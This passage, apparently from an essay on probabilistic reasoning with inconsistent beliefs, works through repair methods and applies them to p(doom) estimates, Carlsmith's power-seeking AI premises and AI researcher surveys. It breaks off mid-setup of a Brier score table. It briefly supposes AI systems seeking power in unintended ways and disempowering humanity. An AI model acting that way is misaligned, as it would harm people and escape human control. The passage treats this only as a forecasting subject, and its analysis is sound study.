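The forecaster can measure how much a probability function violates each judgment instead of asking whether it fits. *Probabilistic Reasoning with Inconsistent Beliefs Using Inconsistency Measures* (Potyka and Thimm, 2015) describes a method that first finds the smallest total violation any probability function can achieve. Among the functions that achieve it, the method then finds the lowest and highest probability of the event in question. If the judgments are coherent, the smallest total is zero and the bounds are those of natural extension.

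The forecaster's three violations are:

- P(A) − 0.5
- P(D) − 0.2 × P(A)
- P(D) − 0.15

The conditional judgment appears in multiplied-out form, as it did in the equations for completions. Each violation is the average profit, under a given function, from buying a $1 ticket at the forecaster's price. If P(A) = 0.5 and P(D) = 0.15, for instance, the average profit on her conditional bet at 0.20 is five cents. The assumption that D requires A is fixed. Potyka and Thimm call such an assumption an integrity constraint and consider only functions that respect it.

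The conditional violation plus 0.2 times the violation of P(A), minus the violation of P(D), equals 0.05 for every probability function. The forecaster can therefore move the conflict from one judgment to another, but she can't remove it. Which judgments it falls on depends on how she adds up the violations.

If she minimises the total size of the changes, P(A) stays at 0.5. Raising P(A) by 0.01 removes only 0.002 of the conflict, so smaller changes to the other two can remove the same amount. Changing either of those two reduces the conflict at the same rate, so any split of the 0.05 between them gives the same total, and P(D) can be anything from 0.10 to 0.15.

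If she minimises the sum of the squared violations, larger violations count disproportionately more, so there is one best split. It raises P(A) by about 0.005 and divides most of the conflict equally between the other two judgments. If she minimises the largest single violation, all three violations must equal 0.05 / 2.2, or about 0.023.

| What she minimises | P(A) | P(D given A) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
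| Sum of the violations | 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Sum of their squares | 0.505 | 0.249 | 0.125 |
| Largest violation | 0.523 | 0.243 | 0.127 |

So the choice of measure determines whether the forecaster reports a range at all. In Potyka and Thimm's example, one expert gives a probability of 0.1 that a share price will rise and another gives 0.8. Minimising the sum of violations allows anything from 0.1 to 0.8, while minimising the sum of their squares or the largest violation gives 0.45. If a third expert says 0.7, the results are 0.7 for the sum (the median), about 0.533 for the squares (the average) and 0.45 for the largest violation (the midpoint of the extremes).

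Restating a single judgment can eliminate the forecaster's range from 0.10 to 0.15. Suppose she adds that the probability of no catastrophe is 0.85, which already follows from her judgment that P(D) = 0.15. Any violation of that judgment now counts twice, so minimizing the sum of violations leaves P(D) at exactly 0.15. Similarly, any number between two numbers is a median of them, but adding a third number leaves only the middle one as the median. The restatement doesn't have this effect on the method that keeps whole judgments, unless she counts the judgments in each group.

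The range also depends on how she writes the conditional judgment. She could measure the change in the number she stated, P(D given A) − 0.2, instead of using the multiplied-out form. The smallest sum then allows only 0.10 for P(D), because raising P(D given A) by 0.01 raises P(D) by only 0.005. The smallest sum of squares gives about 0.112 instead of 0.125. In their 2014 paper, Potyka and Thimm prefer the multiplied-out form partly because it makes the calculation easier. The betting interpretation is a better reason to use it, but it will not persuade a forecaster who cares about her stated number rather than the profit on a bet.

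Multiplying out also brings back the problem that a conditional judgment holds automatically if its condition has probability 0. If the forecaster said only that P(D given A) is 0.2 and also that it is 0.3, the method would find no contradiction and would set P(A) to 0, even though her conflicting estimates of the danger are no evidence that powerful AI will never arrive. Potyka and Thimm report a less obvious case that Jeff Paris published in 1994, with six conditional probabilities about a disease, a symptom and a complication. Changing one of them from 0.1 to 0.0999 forces the probability of the symptom to be exactly 0, when before it could be anything between 0 and 1. The forecaster can avoid being forced to a P(A) of 0 by fixing P(A) above 0 from the start.

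Minimising squares can still leave a range of probabilities. Potyka and Thimm use the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, and suppose that 90% of Quakers are pacifists but only 10% of Republicans are. Minimising the sum of squares puts the probability that Nixon was a pacifist between 0.384 and 0.615. All the functions that minimise the squares miss any given judgment by the same amount, so the range comes only from what the judgments leave undetermined, as it does when a list is coherent. With the simple sum, a range can also come from the conflict, because several ways of dividing it among the judgments may give the same smallest total.

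A forecaster who wants one number can add a tie-breaker. In their 2014 paper, Potyka and Thimm choose the function with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly over the states as the restrictions allow. For the forecaster's range from 0.10 to 0.15, this rule gives 0.15, the most pessimistic value. Half her probability is on powerful AI, and entropy is highest when that half is divided as evenly as the range allows between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The forecaster has given no reason to favor the most pessimistic value.

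### When a conflict spreads to other judgments

A conflict among the forecaster's judgments about AI shouldn't affect what she thinks about an unrelated subject. Potyka and Thimm call this requirement Independence and list it among the properties of their method without an exception for the largest-violation measure, but that measure fails it. Suppose the forecaster adds that a certain party has probability 0.6 of winning the next election. The AI judgments already force a largest violation of about 0.023, so a function can miss the election judgment by that much without increasing the largest violation. Her probability for the election therefore becomes a range from about 0.577 to 0.623 because her AI judgments conflict.

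Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic*, find the same fault in their own method. They use a logic in which claims can be partly true, and the claim that an event is probable is true to a degree equal to the event's probability. They then calculate how close a contradictory list of judgments comes to being consistent and widen every judgment by the amount by which the list falls short.

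In one of their examples, someone gives an event probability 1/2 and its negation 1/3. The shortfall is 1/12, so the event's probability can range from 5/12 to 7/12 and the negation's from 3/12 to 5/12. The only coherent combination within those ranges is 7/12 for the event and 5/12 for its negation. For unconditional point judgments like these, the shortfall equals the largest violation when that violation is made as small as possible, which explains why the two methods share a fault.

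Flaminio and colleagues show the fault with an example in which someone gives one event probabilities of both 0.3 and 0.4 and an unrelated event a probability of 0.6. Their method gives 0.35 for the first event, which seems reasonable, but it also widens the 0.6 to a range from 0.55 to 0.65. They fix this by working in rounds. They find the smallest groups of judgments responsible for the shortfall, loosen those by the full amount, and then repeat the calculation for the remaining judgments. The 0.6 is consistent on its own, so it no longer needs loosening.

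They also try keeping the judgments unchanged and weakening the logic, so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. This avoids the problem that makes natural extension useless for contradictory judgments, but they find that rather little follows from the judgments in the weaker logic.

In all these methods, an extra judgment can widen a range. The forecaster's first two judgments imply that P(D) is exactly 0.10. When she adds P(D) = 0.15 and minimises the sum of violations, the range becomes 0.10 to 0.15. This can't happen with coherent judgments, because each new judgment can only remove completions.

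### Weighting judgments by confidence

So far each judgment has counted equally. But the forecaster may have studied AI timelines for years and only guessed at the danger. *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities* (Nau, 1989) lets her attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each bound she gives.

A person's confidence in a probability bound is the share of her betting money that she would risk at that price. She might say that an event has probability at least 0.65 with confidence 0.5, at least 0.6 with confidence 0.8, and at least 0.55 with confidence 1. She would then stake half her money at a price of 0.65 and all of it at 0.55. A single probability counts as equal lower and upper bounds.

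Nau uses these weights to give every probability function a height. A function that respects a bound has height 1 for that bound. If the bound says that an event has probability at least p, with confidence c, and the function gives it a lower probability, the height is

1 − c × (p − the function's probability) / p.

For a conditional bound, the shortfall uses the multiplied-out form. An upper bound on an event works as a lower bound on its negation. The function's overall height is its lowest height across all the bounds. In the example above, a function that gives the event probability 0.5 has heights of about 0.885, 0.867 and 0.909 for the three bounds, so its overall height is about 0.867.

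Nau uses the heights to define a series of nested sets. The functions with height 1 form the innermost set, those with height at least 0.95 form a larger one, and so on. The forecaster chooses the minimum height. If her judgments conflict, no function has height 1, but sets with a low enough minimum still contain functions, and the function with the greatest height can serve as a reconciled estimate. The heights resemble a probability distribution over probabilities, but Nau rejects that interpretation, so a height of 0.867 doesn't mean that the function has an 86.7% chance of being right.

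Nau's worked example has three possible states and six decisions. The decision maker first gives coherent bounds on the probabilities of state 1, state 2, and state 3 given that state 1 doesn't happen. Two decisions, 2 and 3, could each be best within those bounds. To choose between them, she also gives the midpoints of her narrowest bounds (0.2, 0.3 and 0.65), with a confidence of only 0.1.

The midpoints conflict. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 for states 1 and 2 leave 0.5 for state 3, so its probability given that state 1 doesn't happen is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, not the midpoint of 0.65. The highest function reaches 0.998 and gives reconciled values of 0.1961, 0.2941 and 0.6341. It comes this close to 1 partly because she had so little confidence in the midpoints. With full confidence, the same conflict would lower the maximum to about 0.980.

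Nau then ranks the decisions by how far the decision maker must stretch her judgments to justify each one. For each decision, he takes all the functions under which it has the highest expected payoff, finds the greatest height among them and subtracts it from 1 to get the decision's distance. The distance is 0.0020 for decision 2, 0.0167 for decision 3 and 0.0305 for the next best. Decision 2 is best at the peak, but its distance is still above 0 because the judgments conflict and no function fits them all without some stretching.

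In betting terms, if her opponent must pay a fee before taking any of her bets, the distance is the smallest fee, as a share of her betting money, at which her judgments no longer rule the decision out. Nau suggests setting a limit on the distance, keeping every decision within it, and then thinking harder or bringing in considerations that the analysis left out. He doesn't say she must choose the decision with the smallest distance.

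In the running example, his formula adjusts the forecaster's judgments by different amounts even when she is equally confident in them. If she has full confidence in all three, the peak is about 0.952, at P(A) = 0.524, P(D given A) = 0.273 and P(D) = 0.143. Her P(D) barely moves from 0.15 because a dollar buys many more tickets at $0.15 than at $0.50, so a small mistake in the price costs her more. If she lowers her confidence in P(D) to 0.1, the peak moves to P(D) = 0.119.

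The nested sets can also extend beyond the values from the repairs. With full confidence in all three judgments, the functions with height at least 0.9 give values of P(D) from 0.135 to 0.19. Some of these are higher than any value she stated or implied, because lowering the cut-off loosens every judgment in both directions.

The weights are hard for a forecaster to supply. Nau quotes Freeling, who worked for months on a similar method and still couldn't write down a function that accurately described a person's probability. Nau answers that bets with limited stakes give the weights a definite meaning, and *Indeterminate Probabilities on Finite Sets* (Nau 1992) derives the weights from axioms about preferences. This answer is weaker for AI catastrophe, because nobody can collect on a bet that pays after human extinction. A forecaster could still state her confidence directly, but it would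 no longer have the meaning that Nau's bets give the weights.

### Adding probabilities without worsening the sure loss

A forecaster might leave her contradictory judgments as they are and only avoid becoming more incoherent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, work out which further probabilities she can state under that rule. They measure incoherence by the profit a gambler can guarantee by betting against her, relative to the money the gambler has to put up.

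Suppose a different forecaster gives these probabilities for the three states:

- no powerful AI: 0.5
- powerful AI and a catastrophe: 0.1
- powerful AI without a catastrophe: 0.2

Exactly one of the states must happen, but her probabilities add up to only 0.8. A gambler can spend $0.80 on a set of tickets, one for each state, that each pay $1 if their state happens. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the gambler is certain to make 25 cents on each dollar spent, and no other combination of bets guarantees a higher rate.

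Suppose someone now asks for her P(D given A), and she answers p. A ticket for the conditional bet then costs p dollars. It refunds the p dollars if there is no powerful AI, pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, and pays nothing if there is powerful AI without one. Under her stated probabilities, the ticket is worth 0.5p + 0.1 dollars, with 0.2 of probability still unassigned. Assigning that 0.2 to catastrophe would raise the ticket's value by $0.20, while assigning it to powerful AI without catastrophe would leave the value unchanged.

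Schervish and colleagues prove that the gambler's best guaranteed rate doesn't rise as long as p lies between these two values:

0.5p + 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.5p + 0.3.

Solving for p gives a range from 0.2 to 0.6. Below 0.2, the gambler can make a larger profit. If she said 0.1, he could replace his ticket on catastrophe with a conditional bet and buy fewer tickets on there being no powerful AI. He would then collect $1 in every state for $0.75, a profit of 33 cents per dollar spent.

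The range always includes the answer from the usual formula for conditional probability, which here is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one third. So even an incoherent forecaster has a reason to use the formula, though it is no longer her only safe choice, as it would have been if her probabilities had added up to 1.

The range also corresponds to a set of coherent functions, namely all those that give the three states probabilities of at least 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. These functions differ only in how they distribute the remaining 0.2, and their values of P(D given A) run from exactly 0.2 to 0.6. Schervish and colleagues describe the gambler as someone who holds this set of beliefs and finds each of the forecaster's tickets cheap enough to buy.

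This result covers an incoherent list of probabilities for mutually exclusive states, plus one further quantity. It doesn't directly cover the running example, where the conflict already involves a conditional judgment. More importantly, the forecaster learns only which further probabilities are safe to add. Her original judgments stay unchanged, so the gambler can still profit from them. If P(D) is one of those judgments, she gets no range for it.

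### What the forecaster keeps and what she must supply

The table compares the methods on the running example. The sure-loss approach never revises her stated probabilities, so the last row describes what it would do with them.

| Method | P(D) | Judgments kept exactly | What she must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whole judgments | 0.10 or 0.15 | Two in each function | Nothing |
| Keep whole judgments, then mix | 0.10 to 0.15 | Two, one or none | Nothing |
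| Smallest sum of violations | 0.10 to 0.15 | P(A) in every function | A way to measure each violation |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.125 | None | A way to measure each violation |
| Confidence weights, all equal to 1 | 0.143 at the peak | None at the peak | A confidence for each bound and a cut-off |
| Don't worsen the sure loss | 0.15 | All three | A measure of sure loss |

The proposal is for a forecaster who has no reason to favour one judgment over another, so she has no basis for giving them different confidence weights. But setting all the weights to 1 doesn't treat her judgments equally, because the formula still protects her P(D) more than the others.

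Minimising the sum of violations has a similar problem. It rules out the repair with P(A) = 0.75 only because changing P(A) closes the gap slowly, yet the forecaster's evidence for P(A) = 0.5 could be the weakest of the three. If she can't tell where the mistake lies, she should keep that repair as an option.

Keeping whole judgments, with or without mixtures, comes closest to meeting the proposal's requirements. She only has to supply the list, and the method doesn't favour a judgment because of its size or how she wrote it. But the number of groups she may have to check doubles with each judgment she adds, so the work becomes laborious. Minimising violations scales better. Potyka and Thimm show that minimising either the simple sum of violations or the largest violation is only slightly harder to compute than bounds from coherent judgments.

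If she reports only P(D), she may not notice how much the choice of method matters. Keeping whole judgments and minimising the sum of violations both give P(D) a lowest value of 0.10 and a highest value of 0.15. But keeping whole judgments leaves open a 75% chance of powerful AI by her date, while minimising the sum of violations fixes that chance at 50%.

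## How wide the range for p(doom) becomes

The forecaster's three judgments contradict each other, but her range for P(D) is only five percentage points wide. Her direct estimate is 0.15, and her other two judgments imply 0.10. If her direct estimate had been 0.40, the range would run from 0.10 to 0.40.

A second chain of judgments can widen the range. Suppose she also sorts catastrophes by cause and gives 0.20 to an AI takeover and 0.10 to people misusing AI. If D can happen only in these two ways, and never in both at once, these probabilities imply a P(D) of 0.30. When she keeps as many judgments intact as possible, her range is now 0.10 to 0.30, although her original three judgments haven't changed.

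Missing estimates widen the range far more than contradictory ones. Suppose she never estimated P(D) directly, and she decides she can't defend her guess of 0.2 for P(D given A). Only P(A) = 0.5 is left, so P(D) can be anything from 0 to 0.5, a range ten times as wide as the one the contradiction produced. Keeping whole judgments would never produce this range by itself, because it doesn't drop a judgment that is consistent with the others. She has to choose to have no estimate of P(D given A) rather than use 0.2.

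The same choice comes up when two estimates of one quantity conflict. If two experts whom she trusts equally put P(D given A) at 0.2 and 0.4, she can keep both as possibilities, which makes P(D) either 0.10 or 0.20. If she concludes that neither expert knows, the range for P(D) is again 0 to 0.5.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A longer chain gives her more places to make that choice. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The AI systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans, and they understand what gaining power would let them do. He gave each premise a probability on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true:

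1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
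6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be: 95%.

The product of the six probabilities is 5.14%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, the six numbers fully determine the probability that all six premises are true.

Suppose someone accepts all six numbers but, when asked directly, gives a 10% probability that all six premises are true. To reach 10%, the product of the six numbers has to grow by a factor of about 1.95. Multiplying either 65% by that factor gives 127%, and the 80% and 95% premises also end up above 100%. So if only one number is wrong, it must be one of the two 40% estimates, which would have to rise to about 78%.

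The mistake could instead be the 10%, or it could lie in several premises at once. For example, she could replace both 65% estimates with higher ones, raising their product from 42% to 82%. But every repair that keeps as many judgments as possible puts the probability of all six premises at either 5.14% or 10%. Seven conflicting judgments therefore leave a range of about five percentage points, as three did in the running example.

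Carlsmith discussed several biases that could open a gap between the product of the premises' probabilities and a direct estimate. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise pulls the product down. Someone who never goes above 95% can't give six premises a product above about 74%, however obvious they all are. He also warned that a direct forecast can err the other way, by hiding how many separate things have to happen. The gap therefore doesn't show which estimate to trust.

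Without a stated total, each premise she discards could have any probability from 0 to 1. The overall probability could then be anywhere from 0 to the product of the remaining premises' probabilities. The ranges in the table are derived from Carlsmith's six numbers, but he didn't calculate them himself.

| What the person keeps | Probability that all six premises are true (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
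| All six premises | 5.1% |
| All six, plus a stated total of 10% | 5.1% to 10% |
| All but the 95% premise | 0 to 5.4% |
| All but the 80% premise | 0 to 6.4% |
| All but one 65% premise | 0 to 7.9% |
| All but one 40% premise | 0 to 12.8% |
| All but both 40% premises | 0 to 32.1% |
| All six, each correct to within 10 points | 1.6% to 12.7% |
| All six, read as unconditional probabilities | 0 to 40% |

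Omitting a premise widens the range more when its probability is low. Omitting the 95% premise hardly raises the upper end, while omitting a 40% premise multiplies it by 2.5. This is awkward because the 40% premises concern how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether humanity could recover from a disaster, and a cautious person may well feel she has no basis for estimating either.

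She can also get a wide range without discarding anything. If she thinks each of the six could be off by ten points in either direction (capped at 100%), the range is almost as wide as if she had discarded one of the 40% premises.

Her probabilities give a single number for p(doom) because each is conditional on the premises above it. The last row shows what happens if she forgets this and treats them as plain probabilities. Without any assumption about how the premises are related, p(doom) could then be anywhere from 0 to 40%, the smallest of the probabilities.

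Carlsmith also tested his own numbers with low-end and high-end values for the premises, and his result varied between about 1% and 40%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The resemblance to the last row of the table is a coincidence, since he changed the inputs but kept them conditional. Drawing values at random from a range for each premise narrowed the result, but he noted that this missed some possible correlations between the premises.

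In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used probability distributions of this kind. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. The second claim requires weights on the possible values, which a set of completions doesn't supply.

### Catastrophes outside the chain

All these ranges are for the probability that all six premises are true. An existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI could also happen if some of them were false, so Carlsmith described estimates based on his premises as lower bounds. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, or systems less capable than those in premise 1 might seek power.

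If D is any existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, the six numbers imply only that P(D) is between 5.14% and 100%. The upper bound is 100% because at least one premise fails in the remaining 94.86% of the probability, and the numbers don't limit how likely catastrophe is by another route in those cases. If she adds that no such catastrophe can happen unless the systems in premise 1 are feasible, the upper bound falls to 65%.

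Carlsmith closed this gap by adding "maybe a percentage point or two" for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In effect, he gave catastrophe a probability of between 1% and 2% if at least one premise is false, which puts P(D) at 6% or 7%. The total can coherently exceed the product because it covers more scenarios. Even a P(D) of 10% would be consistent with his six premises if catastrophe had a probability of about 5% when at least one of them is false. The earlier contradiction arose only because the imaginary forecaster gave 10% to all six premises being true together.

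In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his probabilities had shifted and that his overall estimate was now above 10%. This doesn't make him incoherent either, because a person's credences only have to fit together at any one time, and his changed over thirteen months. He gave no new values for the premises, but they need not have changed much. If the two premises he had put at 40% both rose to 56%, the product would be 10%.

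### Looking for a real contradiction

Carlsmith's appendix contains a small contradiction between numbers he published together. To check whether the number of premises affected his answer, he restated the argument with three. He kept the 65% for feasibility, gave 35% to the premise about difficulty without assuming strong incentives, and gave 20% to deployed systems disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.55%, and he described both versions as implying about 5%.

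If all six original premises are true, so are the three new ones. The shorter argument should therefore give a probability at least as high as the longer one's, but it gives 4.55% and the longer one gives 5.14%. Raising the 20% to about 22.6% would remove the conflict. Rounding easily explains a discrepancy of this size, and Carlsmith asked readers to hold all his numbers "very lightly".

Still, this case is useful because the range for the shorter argument's conclusion is wider than the gap between the two versions' estimates. The calculation assumes that both versions describe the same catastrophes whenever strong incentives exist. If Carlsmith kept all of the three-premise version, its conclusion would have a probability of 4.55%. If he gave up only its 20% estimate, futures with strong incentives would contribute 5.14%. His other numbers give a probability of 1.95% to futures where the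 systems are feasible and hard to make safe but the incentives are weak. Without the 20% estimate, catastrophe could happen in all of those futures or none, so the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 5.14% to 7.09%.

The top of the range is therefore about 7.1%. Two numbers that differ by 0.6 of a point produce a range 2.5 points wide, because one repair leaves something undetermined. (As before, this assumes that the condition, here feasibility, has a probability above 0.)

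Few other forecasters allow such a check, because most of the best-known figures are single numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, but they aren't all for the same event. The 46% listed for Paul Christiano, for example, includes both extinction and futures in which people survive but humanity has irreversibly damaged its prospects.

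The figures from September 2026 are also hard to compare. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

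Each of these three gave only one number, so none of them can have contradicted himself. Williams's 70% is conditional on there being no regulation or slowdown. Without a probability for that condition, it is compatible with any overall probability of extinction from 0 to 100%. If he thought the condition had an 80% chance of holding, his overall probability would be between 56% (0.8 × 0.7) and 76%, depending on how likely he thought extinction was in the other futures.

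### Why medians can conflict when nobody does

Most published survey results are medians, and the medians for related questions can contradict each other even when every respondent is coherent. Suppose three people answer the running example's questions, and each person's probabilities match a different one of the three repairs.

| | P(A) | P(D given A) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
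| Respondent 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Respondent 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each row of answers is coherent, but the medians are exactly the forecaster's three incoherent judgments. Averages can be incoherent too. The average P(A) multiplied by the average P(D given A) is 0.136, while the average P(D) is 0.133. Multiplying a survey's median probability that powerful AI arrives by its median probability of catastrophe if it does may therefore give a result that contradicts the median p(doom), even when every respondent's answers are coherent.

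Medians are more informative when one event is a special case of another. If every respondent gives the narrower event no more probability than the broader one, the median for the narrower event can't be higher. Apart from sampling error, this also holds when researchers ask the two questions of separate random samples from the same group. A higher median for the narrower event would then suggest that some people would contradict themselves if asked both questions.

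AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI venues, has run something close to this test. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction.

The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that it drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version, which added a limit of 100 years, had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The lower mean is consistent with coherence, since a time limit cannot make the outcome more probable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey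 December 2023 Edition* suggested that the time limit explained some of the difference between the answers, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

The remaining version asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI advances could cause it, yet the median answer was 10%, twice that of the general version. Perhaps the mention of lost control brought to mind scenarios that respondents to the general version hadn't considered.

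The reversal is weaker evidence of incoherence than "twice" suggests, because answers bunch at round numbers. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when that share passes one half. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the versions as having similar results and concludes that the finding of at least 5% is robust. It also considers the worry that people who rarely use probabilities may say 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. Anyone who used 5% that way would probably give the same answer to every version, so comparing the versions would not reveal the mistake.

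The next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a similar jump. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, describes the results. Of 19,874 researchers invited, 2,052 replied, and the analysis covers 1,580. The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, with 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

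AI Impacts also has pairs of answers from the same people, because in 2023 it asked every respondent a further question about the chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The median was again 5%, but matching medians don't show that each person's two answers are consistent. If one respondent answers 1% and then 20%, and another answers 20% and then 1%, the two medians can still match. Counting the contradictory pairs would tell us more about coherence than comparing medians.

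### The same question in another format

There is a larger discrepancy in forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, the first number in most chains. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or at least very close to it. Yet the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks (1,714 respondents) and in 2116 for occupations (774 respondents). In the round published in 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio.

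Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and this order may have made full automation seem harder.

The answer format also affects the estimates. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed dates, and others gave a date for each of several fixed probabilities. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Each person used only one format, so nobody could notice the difference.

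A forecaster could easily notice that she has two values for P(A), depending on how the question is worded. Suppose her views match the combined forecasts from 2023 and she wants the probability of powerful AI by 2070. She puts it above 50% when asked about tasks, but between 10% and 50% when asked about occupations. If P(D given A) is 0.2 either way, P(D) is between 10% and 20% with the first wording and between 2% and 10% with the second. She is hypothetical, since the two forecasts come from different samples, but the example suggests that a change of wording early in a chain can widen the range as much as a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

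Results are much harder to interpret when a reworded question is put to different people. At a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' general question to researchers and got a median answer in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to the audience having chosen to attend. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" and had people choose from bands instead of filling in a blank, and AI had advanced in the more than two years since the researchers answered. The result therefore can't show how much the wording alone affected the answers.

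### Risk in slow and fast scenarios

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides the most closely linked set of recent figures. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). It defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. It asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI and catastrophes from any cause, under both slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

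| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The medians rise with the date, as they must. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, which is above the 10% for AI alone, as required. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67%. This happens to equal 10% divided by 15%, but the two calculations can differ, and only the institute's compares numbers from the same person.

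These forecasts are all conditional on a scenario, so combining them into a p(doom) requires a probability for each scenario. An earlier part of the same project may not provide those probabilities. According to a critic commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP*, it asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should someone who is only 51% sure. If the critic's reading of the question is right, the answer is a forecast of other people's opinions and can't be used as the probability of slow progress.

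Suppose a forecaster adopts the experts' medians for 2100. She assigns a probability of 0.3 to slow progress, 0.3 to rapid progress, and 0.4 to something in between, for which she has no estimate of the risk. The slow and rapid scenarios contribute 0.6% and 3% to her p(doom), and the one in between can contribute anything from 0 to 40%. Her p(doom), in the institute's sense of catastrophe, is therefore between 3.6% and 43.6%.

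She can remove most of that width without estimating another probability. If she judges only that the risk at a middling pace is no lower than at a slow pace and no higher than at a rapid one, the middle scenario adds between 0.8 and 4 percentage points to her total, and her range shrinks to between 4.4% and 7.6%.

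## The argument for reporting a set, and the objections to it

The forecaster can now work out a range for AI catastrophe, but she still needs a reason to publish it when she could pick one repair and publish a single number. The argument for the range starts from her three judgments, P(A) = 0.5, P(D given A) = 0.2 and P(D) = 0.15:

1. The three judgments cannot all stand.
2. Nothing available to her favours one repair over the others.
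3. If she adopts one repair without such a reason, she claims more than she knows.
4. If she reports all the repairs, she does not.

Therefore she should report the whole set.

The argument for reporting a set is a reconstruction that borrows ideas from philosophers who were mostly writing about people with too little evidence. A forecaster whose own estimates conflict may be in a different position.

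### Staying incoherent

If Premise 1 means only that the judgments are incoherent, arithmetic proves it. But she might ask why she has to be coherent. She can decline the bets that would cost her five cents, and coherent numbers could be worse for her than the ones she has.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, gives a case where they do. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The closest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which would protect him from any Dutch book. He now has to choose between two options with these payoffs:

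| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 |

With this coin, G is worth 4.6 on average and F is worth 3.8. F looks better only to someone who puts heads above 1/3. Joshua chooses G if he uses his credence in heads and F if he uses his credence in tails. Konek adds the average values of these two choices and gets 8.4. If Joshua escapes the Dutch book by moving to 0.5 and 0.5, his decisions get worse, because he chooses F either way and the total drops to 7.6.

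Konek still argues against incoherence. Building on work by Richard Pettigrew, he argues that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones recommend choices that fall less far short of the best ones overall, however things turn out. His measure covers every possible choice between two options, weighted by how likely Joshua is to face it or how much he cares about it.

The forecaster can run a similar test with the Brier score, which penalises each credence by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, count the penalty for a conditional credence only if its condition comes true. The table applies that rule to her judgments, the three repairs and a coherent compromise with P(A) = 0.506, P(D given A) = 0.233 and P(D) = 0.118.

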